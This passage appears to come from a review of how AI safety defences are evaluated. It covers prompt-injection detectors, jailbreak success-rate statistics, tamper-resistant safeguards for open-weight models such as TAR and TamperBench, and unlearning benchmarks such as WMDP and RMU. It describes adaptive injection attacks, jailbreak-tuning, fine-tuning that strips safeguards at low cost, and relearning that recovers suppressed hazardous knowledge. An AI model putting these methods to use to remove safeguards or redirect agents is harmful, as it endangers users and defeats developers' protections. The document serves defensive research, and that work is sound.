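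Usefulness varied just as much. With DataFilter, which removes suspected instructions from the text, the agent's task-completion score rose from 52% to 68% on AgentDojo but fell from 62% to 6% on WASP. SecAlign++, a successor to SecAlign, has the most consistent protection in the table apart from Attention Tracker, but it reduced the agent's score from 52% to 19% on AgentDojo and from 56% to 7% on AgentDyn.

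Geng and colleagues used their own 13 sets of tasks, which included answering questions, summarising reports and completing code. They replaced the toy instructions of earlier tests with realistic ones, such as inserting a phishing link or an advertisement. They used three kinds of attack: the instruction alone, the same instruction combined with stock tricks, and an adaptive attack that rewrites the instruction after each failure. The figures are percentages averaged over the 13 sets.

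| Defence | Usefulness without attack | Success of bare instruction | Success with stock tricks | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 56 | 72 | 99 |
| PISanitizer | 74 | 11 | 4 | 86 |
| SecAlign++ | 58 | 4 | 7 | 21 |
| DataFilter | 63 | 37 | 22 | 58 |
| PromptArmor | 74 | 50 | 58 | 92 |
| DataSentinel | 55 | 26 | 12 | 45 |
| PromptGuard | 66 | 30 | 25 | 92 |
| Attention Tracker | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
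| PIGuard | 72 | 27 | 22 | 79 |

(The paper's text gives different success rates for DataFilter and PromptArmor, apparently because it took them from the columns for usefulness.)

Stock tricks made the attack stronger against the undefended model but weaker against five of the eight defences, probably because the tricks are easy to recognise. A researcher who tested only the standard attack that works best on undefended models might think this was cautious, but would overestimate those five defences.

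The results also depended on the length of the text. On short passages from a question-answering set, PromptGuard stopped every attack that used stock tricks. On long government reports, 83% of those attacks succeeded, compared with 89% without any defence. DataSentinel allowed normal work on the short passages but missed nearly half of the bare instructions. On one set of long documents, it let through only 2% of them, but usefulness fell from 54% to 13% even without an attack. Testing on only short or only long texts would therefore hide one of DataSentinel's two weaknesses.

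Attention Tracker appears to be the strongest defence in both tables, but it reduced usefulness to 15% on average, and to almost nothing on several sets, because it flagged nearly everything. Yet Jia and colleagues had found that it raised no false alarms on either of their benchmarks. The two teams' results for PromptGuard differ in the opposite direction. Jia and colleagues found that it flagged 89% of clean texts from the language tasks, while Geng and colleagues found in PIArena that it reduced usefulness by only 8 points. Each paper would therefore lead a reader to reject a different detector for excessive false alarms. The two teams may have used different settings, but even critical retests evidently cover only some of the possible test conditions.

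The defences were much less effective when the attacker's aim resembled the user's task. Geng and colleagues planted false information in documents that a model was using to answer questions. The attack succeeded 81% of the time without a defence, 67% with PISanitizer and 58% with SecAlign++. When the attack used bare instructions on the same set of questions, it succeeded only 10% of the time with PISanitizer and 5% with SecAlign++. The planted text need not contain any instruction, so these defences were arguably not built to stop it.

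Most of the PIArena results come from one small model, Qwen3-4B, and larger models may respond differently. Geng had also led the development of PISanitizer, although the adaptive attack broke it as easily as most of the other defences. The two retests are not fully independent, since Jinyuan Jia is an author of both.

### Small prompt sets, judges and repeated tries

Some of the differences between these cells are noise. Beyer and colleagues list evaluations that used as few as 40, 50 or 100 prompts. Even with 150 prompts, a measured attack success rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 58%. A defence that stops all 50 attacks in a test could still let through nearly 6% of similar attacks. A review of 445 articles on benchmarks, cited in *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

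Beyer and colleagues grant that small prompt sets take fewer resources to run and are good enough when the effect is large. The fall from 76.7% to 9.8% with circuit breakers on Mistral would show up clearly on 50 prompts. But adversarial training's 3.4-point lead against optimised suffixes would be hard to detect even with 300, because the margin of error on that difference would be nearly 5 points.

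The judge adds errors that more prompts won't remove. Beyer and colleagues ran ten attacks on 25 models and had two widely used judges score the same 5.3 million answers. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25 points for some attacks and up to 24 for some models. Bias that varies like this can change how defences rank. Beyer and colleagues cite evidence that judges wrongly count answers from models with circuit breakers as harmful more often than answers from ordinary models, which would make that defence look worse than it is.

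Beyer and colleagues also examined a published comparison between OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reading from the publication's chart, they estimated that an automated judge scored o1 as safe on about 274 of the 313 StrongREJECT requests and Claude on about 247. If the two models were equally safe, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time. But human judges in the same publication rated the models 92% and 90% safe, a gap that would arise by chance 38% of the time. The automated judge had underestimated the safety of both models, but Claude's by more. Beyer and colleagues add that the publication's overall conclusion still stands, because it also used larger internal datasets.

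Repeating the same attack can raise its measured success rate. Some papers report the average over all attempts, and others count a request as a success if any of N attempts works. Luo and Han used the second definition and sent plain harmful requests to Vicuna, an older open-weight model. 58% of the requests succeeded within five tries and 98% within 80. The figure rose from 46% to 67% for GPT-3.5 and from 5% to 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.

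Judging errors accumulate in the same way. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 1% of safe answers as harmful, and its errors are independent. An attack that never works but gets 60 tries per request would then appear to succeed on

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ = 0.45

or 45% of requests. Beyer and colleagues therefore ask researchers to check the apparent successes of such attacks by hand.

### Limited claims, and the targets of attack papers

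Some researchers claim only that their defence stops unsophisticated attacks, and a test with a strong adaptive attack can't refute that claim. Luo and Han, for example, state that their recommendations cover single prompts from a user who can't see inside the model. Beyer and colleagues note that most research on language models looks for jailbreaks that someone could find in reasonable time, rather than aiming for worst-case robustness, where no input may cause harm. By that standard StruQ and SecAlign did well. They cut the simple attack's success rate on language tasks from 52% to 3% and 6%, which has some value for a company whose attackers mostly copy tricks from the internet, if it can accept the loss of usefulness.

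This reply works only for papers that state the limit, and Zou and colleagues claimed much more for circuit breakers. Papers that do state the limit still need to test on several tasks. Even against the bare instruction in PIArena, which is about as simple as an attack can be, PIGuard's results varied by task. It reduced the attack's success rate from 86% to 15% on short passages, but only from 85% to 80% on government reports.

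Defenders can also answer that attack papers choose which models to attack. In Fang and colleagues' tests, one attack's success rate ranged from 0% on GPT-OSS-120B to 100% on Qwen3-14B. Geng and colleagues found that the same bare instructions succeeded 92% of the time on GPT-4o and 31% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Beyer and colleagues say that attack papers usually report the settings at which their method succeeds most often, without showing how much less it achieves on a smaller budget.

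*Jailbreak Foundry* allows a rough estimate of the effect. For each attack, Fang and colleagues took the published success rate on the most recent GPT model in the original paper's main results, or on another model if there was no GPT result. These rates average 84%, and they were mostly reproducible. When the attacks were rerun under the same conditions, the average changed by only 0.26 points, although individual attacks moved by as much as 20. Fang and colleagues retried only the attacks that had fallen well short of their published rates, which probably raised the average by about two points. The published rates didn't carry over to other models. Across all ten models, with a common judge, the average was between 49% and 60%, depending on how the attack searches for a prompt.

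The choice of target can also hide a weak attack. All 19 attacks that Luo and Han tested succeeded on at least 70% of requests to Vicuna, but 13 of them succeeded on at most 5% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Four of the attacks use a language model to write the prompts. With 80 tries per request, these four succeeded on between 70% and 91% of requests to Vicuna, while sending the plain request 80 times succeeded on 98%.

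## Safeguards for open-weight models: papers that share no common test

Most of the attacks in the previous section changed only the text that a model reads. Attackers can also alter an open-weight model itself, because its developer publishes the weights, the billions of numbers that the model learned in training, for anyone to download. Developers of closed models can filter prompts and block users. Such controls don't work once the weights are public, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out, so the safeguard has to be part of the weights themselves.

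Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activations in a way that weakens its safeguards. The usual method is fine-tuning, in which the attacker trains the model further on chosen examples. Each training step uses a batch of examples to adjust the weights slightly. Ordinary refusal training can fail after a handful of steps. A tamper-resistant safeguard should survive many more, or at least be much harder to remove.

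Researchers test such a safeguard by tampering with the defended model and then running a safety benchmark on it. They have to choose both the tampering method and the benchmark, and either choice can affect the score.

### TAR and the tests it passed

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed a defence called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. It applies the idea of adversarial training, which worked for image classifiers, to attacks on the weights. TAR starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard. It then simulates short fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps and adjusts the weights so that the attacks achieve less. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that minimise

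a × E[ H(attack(θ)) ] + b × L(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, H measures how far the attack has undone the safeguard, and L measures the general ability the model loses. E averages over the simulated attacks, and a and b set the balance between safety and usefulness.

The main test used WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The safeguard suppressed the knowledge (the next section covers this kind of removal), and the attacks tried to restore it. Random guessing scores 25%. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier method, on Llama-3-8B. The figures after tampering are averages over 26 attacks for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other subjects. Most attacks ran for 500 steps.

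| Subject | Accuracy with no defence | RMU, before and after tampering | TAR, before and after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2%, 64.9% | 28.1%, 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.5%, 46.0% | 28.4%, 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5%, 42.2% | 23.6%, 28.6% |

RMU lost most of its effect, while TAR kept most of its own. But TAR also lowered accuracy on general knowledge questions by 10.6 points on average. A lower value of a would have lowered accuracy less, but in the biosecurity test it also left the model easier to tamper with.

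Tamirisa and colleagues also trained a version of TAR to keep refusing harmful requests. They attacked it with HarmBench jailbreaks before and after five kinds of fine-tuning.

| Safeguard on Llama-3-8B | Attack success rate before tampering | Average after tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 14.7% | 72.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 1.4% | 84.8% |
| TAR | 31.4% | 63.9% |

TAR's advantage over the model without it was 35.3 points in the biosecurity test but only 8.6 points here. Tamirisa and colleagues write in the abstract that TAR "greatly improves tamper-resistance", which fits the first result much better than the second. Before tampering, TAR also let through more than twice as many attacks as ordinary refusal training, although they say that this rate was not their priority. Circuit breakers had the lowest attack success rate before tampering and the highest after it.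 Tampering exactly reversed the ranking of the three safeguards, so a paper that covered only the results before tampering would have ranked them in the opposite order from a paper that covered only the results after it.

Tamirisa and colleagues added some of the 26 biosecurity attacks to their test after finding that these attacks broke earlier versions of TAR. One type of attack restored accuracy to 58.7%. When the team included a short version of it in TAR's training, the figure fell to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. Fixing known weaknesses is sensible, but it means that the team partly tuned TAR on the attacks used to test it, so an attack that nobody had thought of might do better than the average suggests.

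### Small changes to the test

The first version of the paper made a larger claim, that TAR could resist up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning in tests with 28 attacks. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined that claim and a similar one for RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's internal activations for harmful text towards random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that a model with the defence still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

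Qi and colleagues used the models the developers had released. They ran only fine-tuning attacks, which both defences were meant to withstand, and changed one part of the test at a time.

| Change to the original test | Result |
|---|---|
| Shuffling the attacker's training examples and running each attack five times | The best run of each of three attacks on TAR restored biosecurity accuracy to over 60%. The original paper had reported about 25% for two of them and 45% for the third. RepNoise failed almost completely in its worst runs under two of three settings. |
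| Using standard training software instead of the developers' own | Attacks on both defences became more consistent and usually more successful. |
| Slightly changing the training schedule | An attack on TAR that had sometimes failed now succeeded reliably. |
| Asking the questions in the model's usual chat format and reading its full answers | Accuracy on the first released TAR model rose from about 25% to over 45% without any tampering. |
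| Fine-tuning on data without the harmful content | Both models recovered much of what the defence had suppressed. |

The original figures lay within the range of the five repeated runs, so they were not wrong. But the original tests had in effect fixed the order of the training examples, so repeating them exactly would have produced the same success. An attacker can run the attack several times and keep the best result, so a defender who reports an average understates the risk.

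Tamirisa and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a software fault. It had overridden the random seeds, so the test attacks presented examples in orders already used in TAR's training. With the fault corrected, TAR consistently resisted attacks for 500 steps, but results varied from run to run at 1,000. They changed the paper's claim to "hundreds of steps". They also found hazardous text in a dataset meant to be harmless, and retrained the model without it.

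The retrained model no longer failed when Qi and colleagues asked the questions in chat format. However, it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions, and tests on a wider range of tasks showed a greater loss of general ability than the original evaluation had. It also answered some harmful requests that the undefended model would have refused. A benchmark of hazardous knowledge could not have revealed any of these side effects.

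Twenty of the 28 attacks were also variations on one approach, using the same dataset with different settings. Two used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. Both teams found that this largely defeated TAR, but the paper's main table gave the average over all 28 attacks. If two of 28 attacks restored accuracy to 70% and the rest left it at 25%, the average would be 28%, hardly above guessing.

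The re-examination covered only the biosecurity version of TAR, and its main attacks ran for 1,000 steps, so it doesn't refute the revised claim about 500 steps. Qi and colleagues don't ask for perfect defences. They compare a useful claim to the rating of a safe, which may certify that an expert with common burglary tools will need more than 15 minutes to open it. Such a rating helps buyers because they can see which tools the tester used and for how long.

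### Thousands of steps or several hundred

What happened to the 5,000-step claim seems to be typical. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review of research on open-weight models by Stephen Casper and colleagues. According to the review, papers on tampering defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but when outside teams tested the defences, the best withstood only several hundred.

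This gap is at least roughly tenfold, but steps vary in size. In TAR's tests, each step in some attacks covered four times as many examples as in others. A defence can also withstand thousands of steps of a badly chosen attack and then fail within a hundred steps of a better one, so a step count means little unless the paper also says how the attacker trained.

Even many steps may be cheap. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that 10,000 steps in one recent experiment cost about $200. At that price, several hundred steps would cost less than $20. The experiment used a relatively small model, and the post's author knows of no rigorous study of how the cost of removing a safeguard grows with model size.

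### Four defences and six benchmarks

Readers could not have compared the defences even if the individual tests had contained no errors, because the papers measured different things. Hossain and colleagues show this with a chart of four defences and six evaluations, three of harmfulness and three of general ability.

| Defence | BeaverTails | StrongREJECT | GPT-4 as judge | MMLU | Open LLM | SST-2 |
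|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | – | – | – | yes | – | – |
| Vaccine | yes | – | – | yes | – | yes |
| Circuit breakers | – | – | – | – | yes | – |
| LAT | – | yes | yes | – | – | – |

Vaccine and LAT both train the model to stay safe when something disturbs its internal activations. Of the six possible pairs among the four defences in this chart, none shares a harmfulness test, and only one, TAR and Vaccine, shares a test of general ability.

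The chart exaggerates how fragmented the field is because it leaves out WMDP and HarmBench. Its row for TAR shows no harmfulness test, although the TAR paper used both. The circuit-breaker paper also used HarmBench, and both papers measured general ability with MT-Bench. However, the circuit-breaker paper ran HarmBench on an untampered model, while the TAR paper also ran it after fine-tuning. Still, nobody could have ranked all four defences from their papers.

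### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

TamperBench replaces these separate tests with a common one. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose developers had added a defence: TAR, circuit breakers, LAT, ReFAT and CRL. They tampered with each model in nine ways. Two of these fine-tuned the model on harmless text, to imitate a customer who weakens the safeguards by accident. Six used harmful examples, and one altered the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

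For each kind of fine-tuning on each model, a program tried 40 combinations of settings. Hossain and colleagues then kept the combination that made the model most harmful without making it much less capable:

worst case = max S(a, s), over all attacks a and settings s with U(a, s) ≥ 0.9 × U₀

S is the model's StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for more harmful answers. U₀ is its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, before tampering, and U is its accuracy after.

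The limit on lost capability matters because an attacker gains little from a model that complies with every request but has lost most of its knowledge. Without the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

All 21 models, including the five with added defences, had a worst case above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Selection probably makes these figures slightly too high, but noise could not produce results this large on every model. In a smaller trial with one or two kinds of tampering, models of 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as vulnerable.

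The choice among the six harmful kinds of fine-tuning made little difference, since their average scores ranged only from 0.76 to 0.84. The strongest kind was usually jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes the model on harmful examples written as jailbreaks. The prompt attacks in the previous section varied much more, with success rates on a single model ranging from 0% to 82%.

A paper that tested only Qwen3 or only Llama models could have reported a general rule that the other family contradicts. Qwen3 models with safety and instruction training usually ended up less harmful after tampering than the base models. For the 4-billion-parameter model, average harmfulness was 0.76 with this training and 0.84 without it. Llama models with instruction training ended up more harmful than the base models, especially at the smallest size, mainly because they gave better answers to harmful requests.

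### What the defences still gained

Two of the five defences reduced harmfulness in some of the tests, despite a worst case above 0.74. The averages in the table come from a second automatic scorer, a small model trained to imitate the first.

| Defence on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Worst case | Average after malicious tampering | Harmful requests refused after malicious tampering | MMLU-Pro before tampering |
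|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.76 | 10% | about 45% |
| CRL | 0.87 | 0.70 | 9–13% | about 45% |
| TAR | 0.76 | 0.41 | 38% | 18% |

TAR lowered the worst case by only 0.12 but the average by 0.35, so it would mainly hinder attackers who don't search for the best method. It also cut the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than half. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but TAR still scored only 24% under more lenient marking.

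TamperBench may also understate TAR's protection in one respect. Its limit on lost capability is relative to the defended model, so an attack on TAR can count as successful if the tampered model scores about 16% on MMLU-Pro, while an attack on an undefended model requires about 40%. An attacker who breaks TAR may therefore end up with a less capable model.

CRL, which groups the model's activations for harmful prompts together, helped mainly against accidental damage to safeguards. After fine-tuning on harmless text, the average score was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without. After malicious tampering, CRL made no difference to the average score from the first scorer. With circuit breakers, LAT or ReFAT, the refusal rate was about the same as with no defence.

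Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. With four of them (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD), average harmfulness after malicious tampering stayed within 0.04 of the undefended average on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Their version of TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut MMLU-Pro scores on the Llama models from around 40% to below 10%, and average harmfulness still reached at least 0.70.

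These failures don't mean that the earlier papers were wrong or that the team had built the defences badly. Before the main test, Hossain and colleagues checked several of them under conditions close to those of the original papers. Booster cut the StrongREJECT score of an older model from 0.18 to 0.03. T-Vaccine kept the share of harmful answers at 7%, better than the 15% its developers had reported. (For RSN-Tune, however, even the developers' own code showed no benefit.)

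After Hossain and colleagues tuned the defences' settings, some did well against a weaker attack that used few training steps and mostly harmless data. Booster lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A variant of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With the same defences, every score was 0.82 or higher after full-strength fine-tuning. These defences may therefore suit a company that lets customers fine-tune a closed model and can inspect the training data, but they offer little protection for weights that anyone can download.

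Some of the team had a stake in these results. Kellin Pelrine had helped develop jailbreak-tuning, the strongest attack, and Samuel Simko and Zhijing Jin had helped develop CRL.

### One harmfulness score for every model

TamperBench can run several harmfulness benchmarks, but its main results use only StrongREJECT. Hossain and colleagues defend this by showing that tampering changes scores on different benchmarks in similar ways. For 48 combinations of a model and an attack, they measured how much each benchmark's score changed, then calculated the rank correlation with the changes in StrongREJECT, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The last column estimates how often a benchmark and StrongREJECT would differ on which of two tampered models had worsened more, assuming the changes are roughly normally distributed. For unrelated benchmarks, the figure would be 50%.

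| Benchmark | Rank correlation with StrongREJECT | Estimated disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 0.71 | 24% |
| SafetyGap (help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks) | 0.66 | 26% |
| Policy-Eval (breaches of developers' usage policies) | 0.54 | 31% |

These correlations are only moderate. By the formula for benchmarks that resemble each other, a correlation of 0.54 would still leave 68% of the inflation that a researcher could get by choosing among independent benchmarks, and a correlation of 0.71 would leave 54%. With 48 combinations, the true value behind the 0.54 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.7, and the range is probably wider because the combinations come from only six models.

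One benchmark is probably enough to support the main finding. Tampering raised the harmfulness of all 21 models so much that three related benchmarks are unlikely to show most of them as safe. The comparison between defences is less secure, because many of the differences are smaller than the effect of changing the scorer. After malicious tampering, undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 with the first scorer and 0.76 with the second. CRL's advantage was zero with the first and 0.06 with the second. A different benchmark could easily change the order of defences this close.

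The worst cases come from at most 189 tampered models, one for each combination of model and kind of tampering. Scoring those models on the other three benchmarks would have taken far less work than the thousands of training runs that produced them, and would have shown whether CRL's small gain, or TAR's larger one, depended on StrongREJECT.

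## Unlearning: methods that forget on one measure and remember on another

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, something it learned. Researchers use the word for both aims, and a method can achieve one without the other.

One aim is to match a model that never saw certain data. A person may have a legal right to have their records erased, or a newspaper may object to the use of its articles. The surest remedy is to train a new model on everything except the disputed data, called the forget set. Retraining a large model costs too much, so an unlearning method looks for a shortcut whose result is nearly the same:

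distance(unlearned model, model trained without the forget set) ≤ τ

The distance can compare the models' weights or their answers, and τ is the difference that the researchers will tolerate.

The other aim is to suppress a dangerous capability, such as knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. The developer begins with what the model should be unable to do, regardless of which documents it learned this from.

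Matching a model retrained without certain data can conflict with suppressing the information in that data. If a developer removes one newspaper's articles about an election, a model retrained without them would still name the winner, because other sources reported the result. An unlearned model meant to match the retrained one should therefore name the winner too. If the developer wanted to suppress the result, the same answer would count as a failure.

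In *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) want to reserve the word for the first aim and call the rest suppression, editing or alignment. They would accept qualifiers such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning" if each label had its own standard of evidence. The unlearning survey *SoK* uses the word for both aims but sorts methods by whether they are intended to remove or suppress. It suggests that data protection law may require removal, while suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge.

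### What each benchmark counts as forgetting

TOFU's questions are about invented authors, so researchers can train a comparison model that has never seen some of those authors with little compute. A common version puts 10% of the data, or 400 questions, in the forget set.

For each question, the evaluators measure how probable the model finds a reworded correct answer and a similar wrong one. They combine the two into a truth ratio, which *OpenUnlearning* defines, slightly differently from the original benchmark, as

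truth ratio = p(right) / (p(right) + p(wrong))

A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with those of the model retrained without the data. TOFU's main score, forget quality, is high when the test finds little difference. Suppose the ratio is typically 0.9 before unlearning and 0.5 for the retrained model, which can only guess. If a method pushes the ratio too far, to 0.1, the unlearned model avoids the right answer instead of guessing as the retrained model does, so forget quality is low.

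MUSE tests for verbatim memory by giving the model the start of a passage from a news article or book and comparing its continuation with the original. The comparison uses ROUGE-L, a score based on how many words appear in the same order in both. If the original continues "resigned on Tuesday after the audit" and the model writes "resigned on Friday after the vote", four of the six words match, so the score is 0.67 even though the model got both facts wrong. MUSE scores answers to factual questions in a similar way, and in both tests a lower score counts as more forgetting.

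MUSE's privacy test uses a membership inference attack, which uses the model's confidence to infer whether a text was in the training data. The evaluators calculate the AUC for separating forgotten passages from passages that were never in the training data, and compare it with the AUC for a retrained model. The goal is to match the retrained model, so an AUC can be too low as well as too high.

For WMDP, evaluators take whichever of the options A, B, C and D the model finds most probable and count the correct answers.

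| Test | Standard of comparison | Result that counts as forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU, forget quality | Retrained model | Similar truth ratios |
| MUSE, verbatim and factual | Original text or correct answer | Little overlap in wording |
| MUSE, privacy | Retrained model | Similar success for the membership attack |
| WMDP | Random guessing | Accuracy near 25% |

A model trained to say "I don't know" about a news story would pass MUSE's verbatim and factual tests, but could still fail the privacy test. A model retrained without the story could fail the factual test if other articles covered the same events, even though it would pass the privacy test.

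Papers that use the same benchmark can apply different standards for forgetting. Yoon and colleagues cite later papers that ran TOFU without the retrained model and counted any failure to reproduce the answer as forgetting.

### RMU on the benchmark it came with

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced an unlearning method together with the benchmark. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* calls the method RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. Like circuit breakers, it works on the model's internal activations and minimises a loss with two parts:

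‖h′ − c × u‖² on hazardous text + α × ‖h′ − h‖² on harmless text

As before, h and h′ are the activations of the original model and of the model being trained. The first term pushes h′ towards a random direction u, with strength c. The second keeps h′ close to h on harmless text, as in circuit breakers, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

Another version of the paper gives detailed results for CUT, a method closely related to RMU. CUT pushes the activations towards those of a novice in the subject instead of in a random direction. MMLU measures how much general knowledge the model kept, and MT-Bench measures how well it can still hold a conversation.

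| Benchmark | Zephyr-7B | Zephyr-7B with CUT | Yi-34B | Yi-34B with CUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| MMLU | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 7.20 | 7.65 | 7.11 |

RMU itself also scored close to chance in the tests of TAR, before tampering, so the claim of near-chance answers holds for both methods.

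Accuracy on MMLU fell only slightly overall, and it held up in college biology and college computer science. But it fell steeply in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the removed material, so the average understates the loss for someone studying virology.

Li and colleagues also looked beyond multiple-choice answers. Probes on the unlearned model's activations did only slightly better than chance, and the team concluded from this that the method did more than hide the information superficially. An automated jailbreak quickly got the answers to two hazardous questions out of the original Yi-34B, but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after a search at least 50 times as long. The team had also withheld 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to publish. Accuracy on these was similar to accuracy on WMDP both before and after unlearning, which is good evidence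 that the public questions can serve as a proxy for more dangerous ones.

### Hidden or removed

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tests that conclusion directly. Deeb and Roger note that a probe can find only information in the activations, while the weights may hold more. They also cite a study in which people jailbroke RMU by hand, although it had resisted many automated attacks.

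The test uses facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events. After a model has unlearned all of them, the evaluators retrain it on four-fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. The retraining data doesn't contain those answers, so a model that gives them must have retained them.

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after the lessons / accuracy of the original model after the same lessons

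Deeb and Roger tested RMU and two other methods on Llama-3-8B, at strengths that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5%. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets of facts from the model's original training, including a filtered version of WMDP. This rate slightly overstates how much knowledge was recovered, because guessing alone scores 25%. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 62%, which is about four-fifths of the original's lead over guessing. The RMU model that Li and colleagues had released also regained most of its lost accuracy.

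The result was different when the researchers fine-tuned the model on randomly generated names and birth years, then made it unlearn them. RMU's recovery rate was again high, but for the other two methods it was below 35%. That is close to the lowest possible rate, because a model that knew nothing would still get about a quarter of the questions right. The two methods seem to have removed the facts on this dataset, while on the other three they had mostly hidden them.

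TOFU and MUSE also teach a model the material by fine-tuning before applying the unlearning method. They may therefore overstate how thoroughly some methods would remove knowledge from the original training, which is what a developer worried about weapons needs to remove. Deeb and Roger tried only one dataset of this kind, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Other evaluations of RMU disagree with one another for similar reasons. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), researchers decoded answers from the models' intermediate layers. With RMU, accuracy was close to chance throughout the network, while a model with ordinary safety training reached 56%. By that measure, RMU removed much more knowledge than safety training did. But the researchers also recovered hazardous knowledge despite most of the protections they tested, and found that further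 training on unrelated material could undo both unlearning and safety training.

A research note by Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, reports that a simple change to the activations restored a significant proportion, but not all, of the hazardous knowledge. They suggest that RMU mainly adds junk to the activations, and that a deeper effect keeps some knowledge inaccessible even after the junk is removed.

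RMU also makes a model produce gibberish when a hazardous subject comes up. This is fine if the goal is to suppress the material, but a model that had never seen it would presumably give a fluent wrong answer.

These results are consistent with RMU's WMDP scores but contradict the stronger claim that the information was no longer in the model. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning mainly for closed models, where the developer can apply it after any fine-tuning by customers and attackers see only the resulting model's output. Deeb and Roger agree that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach, but they test for removal because resistance to jailbreaks is difficult to measure and researchers have tended to overestimate it.

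### Testing the metrics

*OpenUnlearning* combines nine unlearning methods and 16 metrics from TOFU, MUSE and WMDP in one software package. Before that, researchers had usually tied each method to particular benchmarks. RMU, for example, had been introduced only for WMDP.

The package's developers also tested 12 of the metrics on 60 small models, 30 trained with the knowledge in TOFU's forget set and 30 without it. They scored each metric by its AUC, which here is the probability that a random model trained with the knowledge gets a higher knowledge score than a random model trained without it.

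They then checked whether a metric's verdict lasts, using unlearned models that had kept at least 80% of their usefulness. One check compressed the weights by storing them less precisely. Compression can't teach a model anything, so if a metric finds more knowledge afterwards, its earlier verdict was wrong. The other check taught the model the forgotten facts again and compared it with a model that had never seen them:

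relearning score = min(1, rise for the model that never saw the facts / rise for the unlearned model)

A score of 0.5 means the unlearned model regained the facts twice as fast as the other model learned them, so it had probably kept some of them.

| Metric | Tells informed from uninformed | Survives compression | Survives relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
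| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership attack (Min-K) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Extraction strength had the best overall score. It measures how much of an answer the evaluator must supply before the model completes the rest correctly. If the model needs the first 5 words of a 20-word answer, its extraction strength is 1 − 5/20, or 0.75.

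The truth ratio was the best of the 12 metrics at identifying models that had the target knowledge, but one of the weakest after relearning. The membership attack was nearly as good at identifying them, but compressing a model often reversed the result. A developer who relied on the attack could certify a model as clean, then get a different result after compressing it for release. These tests all used TOFU and a model with one billion parameters, so the metrics may rank differently on other benchmarks or models.

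### How the weighting changes the winner

The same team compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU and gave each method three scores between 0 and 1. The forgetting score combines four measures of remaining knowledge, turned round so that higher means less knowledge. The privacy score measures how closely the model resembles a retrained one under four membership attacks. The utility score covers general usefulness and fluency. The overall result is the harmonic mean of the three:

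overall = 3 / (1/forgetting + 1/privacy + 1/utility)

A single score near zero pulls the harmonic mean down almost to zero. The team also calculated a second ranking that left out privacy.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall (place) | Without privacy (place) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 (1st) | 0.49 (6th) |
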